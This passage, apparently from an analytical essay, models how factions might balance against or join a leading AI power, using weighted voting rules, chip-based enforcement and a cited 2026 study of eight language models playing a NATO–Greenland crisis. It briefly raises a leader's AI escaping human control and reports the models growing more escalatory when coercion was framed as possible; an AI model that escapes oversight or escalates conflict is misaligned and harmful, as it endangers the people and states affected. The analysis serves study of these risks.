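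A voting rule could also keep D in the ruling coalition. Suppose the four contenders set up a joint body in which removing members takes more than two thirds of the votes, weighted by power. A, B and C have only 12 of the 22 votes, so they can't remove D. C and D have 15, which is enough to remove A and B. D would then have exactly two thirds of the remaining votes, so it couldn't remove C. The recursion now gives {C, D} as the ruling coalition, and D would need power above 24, rather than 12, to rule alone from the start.

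This brings D into the ruling coalition but leaves out A and B, who were in it under majority rule. It is also fragile, because if D's power rises to 10.1 and its votes rise with it, D could remove C from the pair. C is then no longer a safe partner for a two-member coalition, and A, B and D rule without C. Fixing the votes in a charter would formally prevent this, but D's real power would keep growing.

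Any such rule needs an enforcer. In Ke and colleagues' experiment, the computer counted the votes and paid the players, so a strong player could not ignore the result. An international body would need to control something the leader can't do without, such as chips. The partners would have to keep that control for as long as they wanted the rule to hold, and AI that helped D make its own chips would weaken their control.

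### Combining against the leader or joining it

Some of the case for balancing comes from the coalition models, in which A can't rely on D's promises and a larger lead makes D a more dangerous partner. AI adds a reason that the models lack. Hendrycks and Khoja note that even a leader's allies would be threatened if its AI escaped human control, so those allies might want to stop the project even if they trust its owner completely.

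Balancing can still fail if each member leaves the risk to others. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (Adl and Williams, 2026) describes this problem within NATO, using the example of American pressure on Denmark over Greenland. Even if most allies support a rule against coercion, each has an incentive to let another ally confront the United States. In the paper's theory, enforcement works only if the number of allies taking part passes a tipping point.

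If rivals are unlikely to unite, joining the leader may be the better choice. In the earlier example of unreliable allies, A, B and C all turned up only 42 per cent of the time. At that rate, A's quarter share is worth about 10.5 per cent of the prize on average. If D promises A 30 per cent, A does better by joining D if the chance that D keeps the promise is above 35 per cent.

AI could also enlarge the prize, which the 2008 model keeps fixed. If D's AI doubled the prize, 15 per cent of the new total would be worth more to A than 25 per cent of the old one. Companies and small states that expect large economic benefits therefore have a motive for joining the leader that is mostly absent in a junta. But they still have to believe that D will share the gains once it no longer needs them.

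Whether other factions side with the leader probably depends largely on past relations. An ally that has long had a much stronger partner has some evidence about how that partner behaves, while a rival has to plan for the worst. So the leader's adversaries would probably combine against it, and at least some of its friends would probably join it.

Adl and Williams also tested how language models behave when the strongest ally applies pressure. Eight models played the United States, Denmark, Greenland, NATO, Russia and Canada in 3,604 games. All eight became more escalatory when the prompt presented American coercion as a real possibility. The United States acquired Greenland peacefully in only 1.9 per cent of the games the researchers classed as clean. In the English-language games, prompts about self-determination and fundamental rules of international law brought escalation back to nearly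 its usual level.

The models' behaviour depended heavily on how the prompt described the crisis. More escalation could mean that the weaker players resisted, the United States pushed harder, or both, so it doesn't measure balancing. The players also couldn't remove one another. A closer test would give four or more language-model agents unequal power and let them vote each other out, setting the strongest agent's power at 8 in some games and 13 in others.
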